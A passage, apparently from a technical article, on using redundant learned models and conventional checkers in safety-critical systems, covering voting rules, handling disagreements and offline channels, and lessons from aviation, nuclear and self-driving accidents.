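Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p at 5%, the floor is 1.0% if ρ is 0.5 and 3.3% if ρ is 0.8. At that point, more models of the same kind add nothing, and only less correlated ones can help.

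Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the pair with the fewest joint errors will probably have done well partly by luck. Its joint error rate should therefore be measured on pictures that were not used to choose it.

### Pairing a learned model with a conventional checker

Pairing a learned model with a program that has no learned parts gives the largest difference in design. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the *Simplex* arrangement, in the 1990s. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and a monitor that switches between them. In the related *doer and checker* arrangement, the doer proposes an action and the checker passes or blocks it.

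The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the complex controller's command. If so, the command goes through, even if it isn't the best one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while there is still time. The monitor should return control to the complex controller only once the system is well clear of the limit, or the two may keep swapping.

For example, suppose a learned planner moves the factory arm, and the simple controller can only stop it. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object. If the arm moves at speed v towards a person who approaches at speed w, the brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the arm at a rate a, the distance the two cover before the arm stops is

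w × (t + v/a) + v × t + v²/(2a).

This comes to about 1.02 metres at a speed of 1.5 metres per second, with a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a response time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the gap can shrink by another 0.31 metres before the next check. The simple controller must therefore take over when the distance falls below about 1.33 metres, plus a margin for measurement error.

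Gaps in the training data don't affect the stopping rule in this arrangement because the rule doesn't come from training. Delseny and colleagues write that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, while instructions determine how a conventional one does. Engineers can inspect the formula, test the brakes and prove that the program follows the rule. But they can still overlook a faster arm or a worn brake, and a fault in a scanner that supplies both the planner and the monitor can make both fail. Using the formula also requires trusting the monitor to work when the planner doesn't.

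*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* describes a milder use of the idea in process control. A learned model estimates the readings of unreliable sensors, and the system keeps each estimate within limits or ignores it if it breaks a fixed set of rules. The model can then be useful without being critical to safety. Some standards let a design assign different safety levels to such parts if they are sufficiently independent.

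Some tasks have no suitable checker. Delseny and colleagues note that people usually use machine learning for tasks that are difficult for ordinary programs, such as recognising objects in images. A simple program can detect that something is 1.33 metres away, but it can't reliably distinguish a worker from a sack of flour. If the arm has to pick up sacks, a rule that stops it near every object would make the arm useless. The checker then has to verify a simpler property, such as whether the arm moves slowly near any object. For reading a traffic sign, a program might compare the result with a speed-limit map, but the map could be out of date. Where no conventional method covers the danger, the second channel has to be another learned model, with the overlap problems described above.

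### The cyclist at Motional's test track

A test on a real car shows how a backup can prevent an accident while concealing a fault. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, describes an attempt to make a learned planner easier to understand. The planner scores several possible paths and picks the one most like human driving. The researchers replaced its final scoring layer with a classifier for concepts such as "Close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that scores paths using only those concepts. The display therefore showed the values the planner used to choose a path.

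On a private track, a safety driver repeatedly switched on self-driving mode while approaching a cyclist. The car stopped each time, but the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching the system on at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate safety system had braked because a collision was imminent.

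The common summary that the main planner missed the cyclist is therefore correct, but the car's perception system did detect the cyclist. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* blurs this distinction by describing the model as not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The distinction matters for diversification because a second learned planner with different weights but the same list of inputs would also have missed the cyclist.

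In their 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues describe the backup as rule-based, which makes this a working example of a learned doer and a conventional checker. The backup may not have been fully independent of the planner. If both used the same perception system, neither could have reacted to a cyclist whom that system missed. Writing for Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) adds that the test used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. The test is therefore not evidence that the company's current cars have this fault.

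The people in the car mistook the good stops for proof that the planner worked. Engineers should record every intervention by a backup as a failure of the main channel, even when nothing bad happens. The concept display helped expose this fault, but it isn't a substitute for a second channel. On new data, only 23% of the concepts it reported were correct, and it reused most of the planner's network, including any blind spots there.

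### What counts as evidence of independence?

A designer who can show that two channels fail independently can multiply their error rates to get a much lower rate of joint failure. If each factory model misses 1% of workers and the misses are independent, both miss the same worker in one picture in 10,000. However, finding no joint misses in a test on 10,000 pictures of workers would not establish independence. That result has a 37% chance of occurring if the misses are independent, and still has a 5% chance if joint misses are three times as common.

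The error dependency α is harder to measure because only the pictures that one model gets wrong provide information about it. In a test with 1,000 pictures of workers, a first model with a 1% miss rate would miss about 10 workers. If the second model found all 10, α could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, whereas it would be 1% if the models failed independently. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the second model would have to find all of about 300 workers missed by the first, and collecting that many misses would take about 30,000 pictures.

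Small tests can also make one kind of diversity look better than another. The Tsukuba group's web page, *N-version Machine Learning System* (Laboratory for System Dependability), describes a test on 980 images of the digit 0. Three different algorithms all failed on the same two images, while one neural network given original, noisy and rotated versions of each image failed on all three versions of just one. The page recommends the single network as much cheaper to build and run. It may be cheaper, but the 95% ranges for the joint error rates overlap widely, at about 0.03% to 0.7% for the three algorithms and 0.003% to 0.6% for the single network, so a difference of one image cannot show which method is safer.

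These calculations also assume that the test pictures are independent of each other, which consecutive frames are not, and that they represent the factory's real conditions. A more basic problem, which Machida notes in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System*, is that nobody can obtain the full set of inputs on which a model errs, or the true distribution of inputs in use. Testing more pictures from the same summer afternoon is little help in predicting errors on winter night shifts.

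The case that two channels fail differently is stronger when it combines several kinds of evidence. Engineers can trace the channels back to their data, labels, starting weights, sensors and power supplies, and list everything they share. They can count joint errors separately for darkness, glare, unusual clothing and other difficult conditions, since an average can hide a condition in which both models nearly always fail. They can also cause faults on purpose, such as a dirty lens or a wrong clock, and check whether one fault disables both channels.

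Even then, the safety case needs only an upper limit on how often both channels fail together, which testers can measure directly. It doesn't need to claim that the channels are independent. If 1,000 suitable pictures produce no joint miss, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%, or 30 times the figure from multiplying the two error rates. The 0.3% limit is based on test evidence, but a designer who uses it may need more testing or another safeguard.

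Once the arm is running, errors that both channels share won't appear in a log of disagreements, so the factory needs people or a separate sensor to check a random sample of the pictures on which the channels agreed.

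## What should the system do when its channels disagree?

Suppose both factory cameras are working, and one model outputs "person" while the other outputs "clear". Since the outputs don't show which model is wrong and the arm can't wait for an investigation, its designers have to choose the response in advance. Six responses are common.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take the more cautious output | An action that does no harm when it is unnecessary | Frequent needless interventions |
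| Abstain and run again on new input | Time for another reading, and input that will change | The same disagreement, or a wrong agreement |
| Hold the last agreed output | A slowly changing situation and a time limit | Acting on old information |
| Call a further channel | A channel that is fast and has different weaknesses | A tie-breaker that repeats the error |
| Hand over to a person | Enough time, and someone alert who can see what is happening | A late or careless decision |
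| Trip | A safe state within reach | Lost production |

Designers often arrange several fallback responses in a fixed order. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a design for automated driving, the car first continues along its last planned path, which covers only a limited time ahead. If that path is no longer safe, the car follows a prepared fail-safe path, and as a last resort it makes an emergency stop. The emergency stop is exempt from the safety checks because the car has no further fallback.

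Channels can disagree even when both are working correctly. If the two cameras take their pictures a moment apart, someone stepping into the zone may appear in only one picture. The driving-technology company Mobileye points out that two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but may reasonably differ on whether to yield to it. So when two channels propose different paths, checking that each path is safe makes more sense than requiring the paths to match.

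### When the cautious output is dangerous too

Stopping the robot arm is harmless, so the arm can stop whenever either model outputs "person". On a motorway, failing to brake for a stationary car causes a crash, but braking hard when nothing is there can also cause one, because the car behind may not stop in time. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The method treats missed braking and unnecessary braking as separate hazards, each with its own safety requirement.

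A made-up example shows how badly the cautious rule can do. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous obstacle. Each of two channels misses it 1% of the time, and each reports a non-existent obstacle in 0.1% of the other frames. If their errors are independent, then in a million frames the channels disagree about a real obstacle twice and about an imaginary one 2,000 times, so only about one disagreement in 1,000 involves a real obstacle.

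Let P be the probability that the obstacle is real, C the harm from not braking when it is, and B the harm from braking hard when it isn't. Braking hard reduces the expected harm only if

P × C > (1 − P) × B.

If C is 100 times B, braking hard is worthwhile only when P is above about 1%. Here P is 0.1%, so braking hard at every disagreement would do more harm than good. Ignoring every disagreement is also a poor rule, because the car would keep driving towards about 2% of real obstacles. A milder response, such as easing off the accelerator, does very little harm if the obstacle is imaginary and gives the channels time for more readings.

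BMW's approach is to add a third channel. In the simplified design that Werling and colleagues describe, camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) each have their own tracking software, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. A single false detection can't stop the car, and a single miss can't prevent a stop. In one worked example, the three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Allowing for luck, the estimated miss rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and the vote fails with probability

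p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes independent misses, which Werling and colleagues present as a first analysis. A thousand encounters with three misses in total could not confirm it.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) allows for some dependence between subsystems' errors. If each of three subsystems errs with probability at most p, and any two err together at most c times as often as independent ones would, a majority is wrong with probability at most 3cp². This limit applies both to dangerous misses and to dangerous "ghosts" (detected objects that don't exist). If c is large, the limit can exceed the error rate of a single model. In the earlier example of the crouching worker, p was 5% and c was 8, so the limit is 6%, compared with 5% for one model alone.

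A second channel can make a car perform worse if its disagreement with the first triggers a fixed response. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several architectures in tests where only the second channel detected a ghost object, one that wasn't really there. The two architectures with a fixed intervention braked severely and were available less of the time, while a car with only the first channel was unaffected.

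A graded decision, such as how hard to brake, may not produce a majority. Mobileye therefore uses an arrangement it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback, which resembles the doer and checker described earlier. If the guardian rejects the primary system's action, the system uses the fallback's action instead.

### Abstaining and running again

An ordinary image classifier has no output for "don't know", so it names a class even for a picture it can't interpret. A 2oo2 voter adds that option by giving no answer when two networks disagree. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* measured the effect with the digit networks described earlier. When both networks agree, the study counts a correct digit as a true positive and a wrong digit as a false positive. It counts everything else as undecided.

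| Networks (accuracy of each alone) | True positives | False positives | Undecided | Correct if scores are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 98.40% and 98.49% | 98.15% | 1.12% | 0.73% | – |
| Convolutional, 99.58% and 99.51% | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% | 99.63% |
| Convolutional, 99.58% and 99.61% | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% | 99.63% |
| Convolutional, 99.51% and 99.61% | 99.38% | 0.25% | 0.37% | 99.66% |

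The last column comes from a different voter, which adds the two networks' scores for each digit and always gives an answer. Comparing the two voters shows how many right answers the system loses by abstaining. For the first convolutional pair, adding scores gave 9,963 right answers and 37 wrong ones. Requiring agreement gave 9,933 right answers, 21 wrong ones and 46 undecided pictures. Adding scores can't change an answer that both networks already give, so it must have got 30 of the 46 undecided pictures right and 16 wrong.

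Abstaining therefore lost 30 correct answers and avoided 16 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as no answer, as it would when the error is missing a worker, but not when sorting letters. A single network can also abstain when its two highest scores are close together, but in the study this reduced wrong answers only slightly and left more pictures undecided.

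When the models disagree, the voter can run them again on a new frame, which may help if the worker has moved or the glare has passed. But it must not keep retrying until they agree, because each retry gives them another chance to agree on the wrong answer. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of missing a crouching worker in any frame, independently of the other model and of earlier frames. In a given frame, both output "clear" 16% of the time, both output "person" 36% of the time, and they disagree 48% of the time. If the arm stops at the first disagreement, the system misses the worker 16% of the time. If the arm keeps moving while the voter retries until the models agree, the system misses the worker in 16 cases out of 52, or 31% of the time, which is nearly double.

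The safer design stops or slows the arm while it retries, and requires more than one agreed "clear" before the arm speeds up again.

### Holding the last agreed output

A system can also briefly keep using the last output its channels agreed on. This suits an aircraft, which can't stop to wait for better data. The time limit should depend on how fast the situation can change. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in 1.2 seconds, so the factory arm can't rely on a "clear" that is 1.2 seconds old.

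Airbus used a hold of the same length for the *angle of attack*, the angle between an aircraft and the oncoming air. The hold contributed to an accident on 7 October 2008 on Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The official Australian investigation report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), explains how. Three units supplied angle-of-attack values, and the flight control computers normally used the average of the first two. If either of those deviated significantly from the other values, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds.

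One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The rule was very effective against single spikes but couldn't handle several spaced 1.2 seconds apart. The computers responded to the false data by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

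This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards. More generally, designers should plan the end of a hold as carefully as its start. A channel that has just produced false values should have to give consistent readings before the system uses it again, and the system should treat repeated holds caused by one channel as evidence against that channel.

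### Waiting for a disagreement to persist

A *persistence rule* ignores a disagreement until it has lasted for a set number of frames. The two models in the crouching-worker example disagreed on 6% of pictures. If the factory tripped the arm at every disagreement, ten frames a second would mean a stop every 1.7 seconds on average. If d is the share of frames with a disagreement and frames are independent, the average number of frames until k disagreements occur in a row is

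(1 − dᵏ) / ((1 − d) × dᵏ).

With d at 6% and ten frames a second, this gives:

| Disagreements in a row before a trip | Average time between trips | Delay after the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 seconds | None |
| 2 | 29 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 2.3 hours | 0.3 seconds |

For three in a row, the formula gives about 4,900 frames. The rule looks better than it is because each extra frame makes trips much rarer and adds only a tenth of a second.

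Consecutive frames from a real camera are nearly the same picture, so a disagreement in one frame usually continues into the next. Suppose it has an 80% chance of continuing each time, and the models still disagree on 6% of frames overall. A new disagreement then begins in 1.2% of frames, and 64% of those last for at least three frames. The arm would trip about every 130 frames, or every 13 seconds, compared with every eight minutes if the frames were independent. The factory has to measure this interval on its own recordings, because the 6% alone isn't enough to calculate it.

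The delay also increases the distance needed for a safe stop. With the arm and a worker approaching each other at a combined 3.1 metres per second, 0.2 seconds adds 0.62 metres. A rule that requires three disagreements in a row can also miss a lasting fault. If the channels disagree in two frames out of every three, the count never reaches three, however long the fault lasts. Counting disagreements within a window, such as six in the last ten frames, catches this fault, but the response is slower if the window is long.

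A delay intended to suppress false alarms contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing the road, according to the official accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's engineers had added "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It held back any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the safety driver. The car could still have reduced the impact by braking at that point, but the driver began braking only after the collision.

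Uber's rule suppressed every planned braking action during the wait. A better rule would start with a mild response at the first sign of danger and delay only the severe response. The factory arm could slow to a very low speed at the first disagreement and trip at the third.

### Running the software again on a third computer

A third computer can sometimes identify which of two channels is faulty. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed a scheme that uses the third computer only when needed. Two computers run the same driving software on the same input. After each calculation, each converts its output into a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one bit of the output changes, and the two compare hashes.

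If the codes differ, a third computer fetches the recent inputs, finds the one that caused the mismatch, and repeats the calculation with its own copy of the software. The system treats the original computer whose code matches the third computer's as healthy and shuts down the software on the other. The third computer takes over the faulty computer's work until a restart brings it back. One spare computer can serve many programs. For driving software that fills ten computers, Stoffel counts 21 machines, compared with 30 if every program ran three times.

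Stoffel tested the scheme on a bench and in a heavy truck running lane-detection software. The scheme identified the faulty computer and recovered, but this took up to 3.2 seconds, during which the truck would travel more than 50 metres without fresh output. Stoffel puts a human driver's reaction time at about 1.6 seconds and concludes that the system needs to be faster before it goes into production. A faster network between the computers would help, because fetching the old inputs takes much of the time.

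The scheme is designed for random hardware faults, and the dissertation leaves systematic faults out. Suppose the factory's model A outputs "person" and its model B outputs "clear". Rerunning either model on a third computer would only repeat its output, which would show that the original computers are working but leave the disagreement unresolved. Comparing hashes wouldn't help with two different models, because their exact numbers differ even when both find the same worker.

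The third channel needs different information, such as another sensor's readings, to settle a disagreement between two learned models. A third model trained on similar pictures is a weak tie-breaker because disagreements occur mostly on hard pictures, where it is also likely to be wrong. In the crouching-worker example, every disagreement is about a crouching worker, so a third model of the same kind would give the wrong answer in 40% of disagreements.

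### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so it acted on the false reading without checking it against the other sensor.

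Comparing the two sensors would have helped even without showing which was wrong. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so switching it off is a safe response to a disagreement. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison, which the original omitted, and keeps MCAS off if the sensors differ too much.

Comparison still fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because both have iced up, so Boeing's later design also checks whether each reading is plausible. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes software monitors that compare a sensor's behaviour with what should happen in each phase of flight. The sensor's vane should respond when the nose rises at take-off, and its response should change as the aircraft accelerates and the force of the air increases. If it doesn't, the software marks the sensor as faulty and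 either blocks its data or substitutes a default value. Removing the faulty data also protects other systems, since a false angle of attack can distort the calculated airspeed and altitude.

Engineers are also working on ways to estimate a missing value from other measurements. Airspeed, attitude and acceleration are physically related, so a computer can use the others to check a suspect reading or temporarily replace it.

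The factory could use a similar check. If a light barrier at the entrance registers someone going in but not coming out, a "clear" from both cameras is implausible and the arm should stop. Such a check can catch an error that both models share, but it would miss someone who climbs over the fence, because they wouldn't break the light beam.

### Handing the decision to a person

A person can often settle a disagreement that the models can't, for example by recognising a crouching worker at a glance. Asking a person works well when the decision can wait, as when an inspection system can set a part aside. On the road there is rarely enough time. At 60 km/h, a car travels 27 metres during a reaction time of 1.6 seconds, and a driver who has been reading needs longer than that to understand the situation.

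A handover therefore needs a default for when nobody responds. In an example specification by Werling and colleagues, the car asks the driver to take over when it approaches conditions it can't handle, such as rain or roadworks. If the driver doesn't take over within a set time, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane. Uber's test car handed over control when a crash was about to happen, and its only default during the second when its response was suppressed was to keep driving.

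Frequent alarms make people worse at responding to them, an effect called *alarm fatigue*. At one alarm every eight minutes, a factory supervisor would get 60 in an eight-hour shift. If one alarm in 1,000 involved a person in danger, the supervisor would see a real case about once every 17 shifts, after dismissing hundreds of false alarms. Alarms can also arrive faster than anyone can assess them. On Qantas flight 72, the crew received many warnings, most of them spurious, and were still evaluating them when the aircraft pitched down two minutes after the fault began. The ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate, so more diligence would not have solved the problem.

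People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A supervisor who reads "clear, 98% confidence" before looking at the picture is more likely to judge the zone empty. The display can reduce this bias by showing the picture first and the models' outputs only after the supervisor has answered. The factory can also mix in pictures with known answers to measure how often supervisors catch a worker whom one model missed. It needs this test to justify treating the supervisor as a reliable channel.

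### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

All these responses begin with a disagreement, so an error that both channels share triggers none of them.

In the digit experiments, the first fully connected network had an error rate of 1.6% overall, which fell only to 1.13% when the second fully connected network agreed with it. Agreement between the first two convolutional networks was better evidence of a correct answer, halving the error rate from 0.42% to 0.21%. In the crouching-worker example, agreement reduces the chance of error from 5% to 2.1%, but would reduce it to 0.3% if the models were independent.

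Mobileye overlooks this difference when describing its safety method. It calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the probability that its camera subsystem misses it by the probability that its radar and lidar subsystem misses it. This is correct only if the two subsystems' misses are independent.

A falling rate of disagreement may mean that the models have become more accurate, or only that they have become more alike. They can become more alike if the factory saves on labelling by retraining both models on pictures to which they gave the same answer, using that answer as the label. Every shared miss then enters the training data labelled "clear", and the models will agree on it more reliably than before.

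## What should happen when one channel is offline?

A channel may be offline because it has failed, technicians are cleaning its camera, or engineers are installing a new model. While the channel is offline, the voter can leave it out and use only the other channels' votes, which is called a *bypass*, or count it as a vote to trip.

A bypass changes MooN voting to M-out-of-(N − 1), because the remaining channels must supply all M votes. Counting the channel as tripped changes it to (M − 1)-out-of-(N − 1), because one vote is already in. Suppose the factory has three channels with the error rates used earlier (1% misses and 2% false alarms, all independent):

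| Third channel | Rule | Missed trips | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2oo3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Bypassed | 2oo2 | 0.0199 | 0.0004 |
| Counted as tripped | 1oo2 | 0.0001 | 0.0396 |

Bypassing the offline channel makes misses about 67 times as common, which is twice as many as a single channel would have. Counting it as tripped cuts misses to a third of their rate with every channel working, but at three pictures a second the arm would stop needlessly about every eight seconds, compared with every five minutes before.

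Shared errors make the difference smaller. In the crouching-worker example, where each model misses 5% of the time and α is 0.4, the combined miss rate rises from 4.4% to 8% if the offline channel is bypassed and falls to 2% if it counts as tripped.

If nobody chooses how the voter should treat an offline channel, the wiring determines it by default. If the voter acts only when it receives a "person" signal, a dead channel is treated as if it were sending "clear", which has the same effect as a bypass. If each channel must instead keep sending "clear", and the voter treats a lost signal as "person", a dead channel counts as tripped. The second design is safer because a channel is bypassed only when someone does it deliberately.

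### How a reactor keeps two-out-of-three voting

A fourth channel mostly resolves this dilemma. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this arrangement in one family of pressurised-water reactors in *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* (2004). Four channels, A to D, measure each important quantity, such as pressure, and the reactor shuts down if any two readings of that quantity are beyond its limit. Six logic circuits each monitor one pair of channels: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Bypassing channel A disables the three circuits that include A. The other three still cover every pair of the remaining channels, so the rule becomes 2oo3.

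With the factory's error rates, the bypass would raise the rate of missed dangers from 0.000004 to 0.0003 and lower the rate of spurious trips from 0.0023 to 0.0012. The remaining channels work as an ordinary three-channel system, in which, according to the NRC, no single further failure can cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one. An interlock stops operators from bypassing the same measurement in a second channel.

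If one channel fails, operators have an hour to put it in bypass or trip. If two fail, they must bypass one and put the other in trip, which leaves 1oo2. Otherwise, one bypassed channel and one failed channel could leave 2oo2, which the plant's safety analysis does not cover. Having one channel in bypass and another in trip also prevents routine testing. Technicians have to bypass a channel to test it, but the interlock allows only one bypass, and putting a second channel in trip would shut the reactor down. One of the failed channels must therefore be working again before the next scheduled test.

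Boiling-water reactors can use the same scheme. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a design for two reactors planned in Texas, in which each of the four divisions has its own key-operated bypass switch. Turning one key changes the logic to 2oo3 and blocks the other three switches.

Before a plant may take full advantage of its fourth channel, it must demonstrate adequate independence between channels, and NRC staff must approve its case in a safety evaluation report. Each channel must be physically and electrically independent of the others. The protection channels don't feed the systems that control the reactor, so a faulty sensor can't upset the reactor and disable part of its protection at the same time. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) is a later edition of these rules, so a plant's current requirements may differ in detail.

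This kind of independence protects against fires, short circuits and failed power supplies. The four measurement channels could still share a design fault, since the NRC describes them as identical. Before copying the reactor's bypass rule, the factory would also need to measure how often its models fail together.

### Why plants test channels in bypass

Counting a channel as tripped during a test is the cautious choice, but it makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely. Miller (1996), writing for the equipment maker Westinghouse in *Bypass Test Instrumentation for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2*, argues for testing in bypass instead. Technicians at this Texas plant used to put most channels in trip while they tested them. A technician's mistake, a brief disturbance or a fault in one other channel could then shut the reactor down. Testing in bypass avoids these shutdowns and the stress they put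 on the plant.

The argument is sound for four channels but weaker for three. Miller notes that some of the plant's functions use two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting. Bypassing one of those channels leaves 2oo2, in which both remaining channels must vote for a shutdown. A failure in either one could prevent a shutdown during the test, so the argument depends on keeping tests short.

The equipment also makes a bypass hard to forget. Technicians need a key to bypass a channel, and an alarm window in the control room shows which of the four channel sets has a bypass. One type of bypass panel can't bypass anything if it loses power. NRC also ruled out using temporary wires or disconnected leads to bypass a channel for routine tests. The software equivalent would be an engineer editing a configuration file by hand. The factory should forbid that for the same reason, which is that nobody else would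 know a channel is missing.

### When only one model remains

With two channels and 1oo2 voting, counting the offline channel as tripped stops the arm until the channel returns. Bypassing it leaves only one model able to stop the arm. If the models' errors are independent, the miss rate then rises from 0.01% to 1%. In the crouching-worker example, it rises only from 2% to 5%, because the second model was adding less protection.

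The factory also loses its way of noticing errors. When two models are running, many faults, such as a smear on one lens, show up as disagreements. If a single model starts to miss people, it outputs "clear" and the log looks normal.

A 2oo2 system can fail even more badly. If its voter treats the missing channel as "clear", the other channel cannot stop the arm.

A machine with a safe state should stop by default, and planned maintenance can wait until the arm is idle. A car on a motorway can't stop so easily, so it needs another check on the remaining model while it keeps driving. One option is a safety monitor, a form of the supervision described earlier. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes such monitors as a promising way to make these systems safer and warns against blindly trusting a perception model in safety-critical decisions.

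Another option is to make the remaining channel's output more cautious. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would be safe if its perception were perfect, and describes how to change an imperfect model's output so that the whole system stays safe. The method uses a *perception contract*, which bounds the model's error, to work out which true situations could have produced a given output. For example, if a model measures a worker's distance as 3 metres and is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, the arm should act as if the worker were 2.5 metres away. The guarantee depends on the bound being correct, and if the model misses the worker altogether, there is no distance to correct.

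### Restarting modules on a timer

The 2025 study of rejuvenation by Wen and colleagues gives a voting rule for each number of working modules. With three modules working, the voter needs two matching outputs. With two, the outputs must match, or the voter skips the decision. With one, the voter accepts whatever that module outputs. The last rule is hard to defend for a safety function, because the system can no longer abstain just when nothing is checking the remaining module.

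A module in the study is healthy, compromised (still responding, but wrong more often) or non-functional. The system restarts any module that stops responding. It also restarts one module at random on a timer, because a compromised module may go unnoticed.

To get realistic numbers, Wen and colleagues trained three networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, on German traffic signs and tested them on 12,630 pictures, where their accuracy was 96.0%, 92.1% and 93.0% respectively. They then damaged each network by changing a single weight to a random value, which reduced accuracy to between 75% and 77%. The average error rate was 6.3% for a healthy module and 24.0% for a compromised one. The published paper gives α as 0.370 and an earlier preprint gives 0.444, but the results in both versions match 0.370.

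From these numbers they calculated the reliability of the system in each state, meaning the probability that it doesn't output an error:

| Healthy | Compromised | Off | Reliability as reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.882 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.816 | |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.927 | 0.799 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.944 | |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.911 | |
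| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.937 | |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.760 | |

Two of the reported values look wrong. Three compromised modules supposedly do better than two healthy ones and a compromised one. The cause seems to be a misplaced bracket. The paper's Equation 1 gives the probability that a 2oo3 vote is wrong as

3αp(1 − α) + α²p,

which equals the (3α − 2α²)p derived earlier. Equation 5, which produced the table, has

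[3αp(1 − α) + α²] × p.

The first term now contains p twice, which makes it about 16 times too small. If errors are independent, α equals p, and the result should be the ordinary 2oo3 error rate of 3p² − 2p³. Equation 1 gives this result, but Equation 5 does not. The mistake is in both the preprint and the published paper. With Equation 1, reliability falls steadily as more modules become compromised, as expected.

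The error also affects the study's main comparison, which averages results across the states, weighted by how often each occurs. In the model, a module stays healthy for 1,523 seconds on average (about 25 minutes), and a compromised one takes another 1,523 seconds on average to stop responding. A restart takes half a second, and the timer triggers one every 300 seconds.

| System | Restarts only after a module stops responding | Restarts on a timer as well |
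|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two models | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three models, as reported | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| Three models, corrected | 0.861 | About 0.92 |

The corrected figures come from putting Equation 1 into the study's model. Without the timer, the four states with three working modules are about equally common, so the reported 0.903 is the average of the first four rows in the previous table. Correcting two of those rows lowers that average to 0.861. With the timer, three models score about the same as one.

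### Why two models seem to beat three

Two models score higher than three in either version (0.967 against 0.953 as reported) because the study doesn't count a skipped decision as an error. Two healthy models agree on a wrong answer for 2.3% of pictures and disagree, giving no answer, on another 7.9%. They answer correctly on 89.7%, less than the 93.7% for one healthy model. If the system needs an answer every time, two models are a worse choice than either one or three.

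The comparison is mostly between voting rules. If the three-model voter also skipped whenever its models disagreed, three healthy models would be wrong on about 0.9% of pictures, fewer than the pair. Wen and colleagues do say that two versions can do better when the voter can safely skip an output. That condition holds for a factory arm that stops when its models disagree, but not for a car that has to read every sign.

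The finding about timed restarts is more useful. Restarts raised reliability in all three systems, and a single model with them (0.920) was more reliable than three models without them, even by the uncorrected figures. But a restart clears only accumulated faults and attacks, so it would not fix a blind spot such as the one for dark overalls.

### Forty simulated drives

Wen and colleagues also tested the restarts in the driving simulator Carla, using three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5. They drove each of eight routes five times with timed restarts and five times without. Each drive lasted about 30 seconds. Modules became compromised after 8 seconds on average, and the timer restarted one module every 3 seconds. None of the 40 drives with timed restarts ended in a collision, compared with 33 of the 40 without them.

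On one route, five drives produced no collisions at an interval of 3 seconds, one at 5 seconds, two at 7 and three at 9. The numbers are small, but collisions increased with each longer interval.

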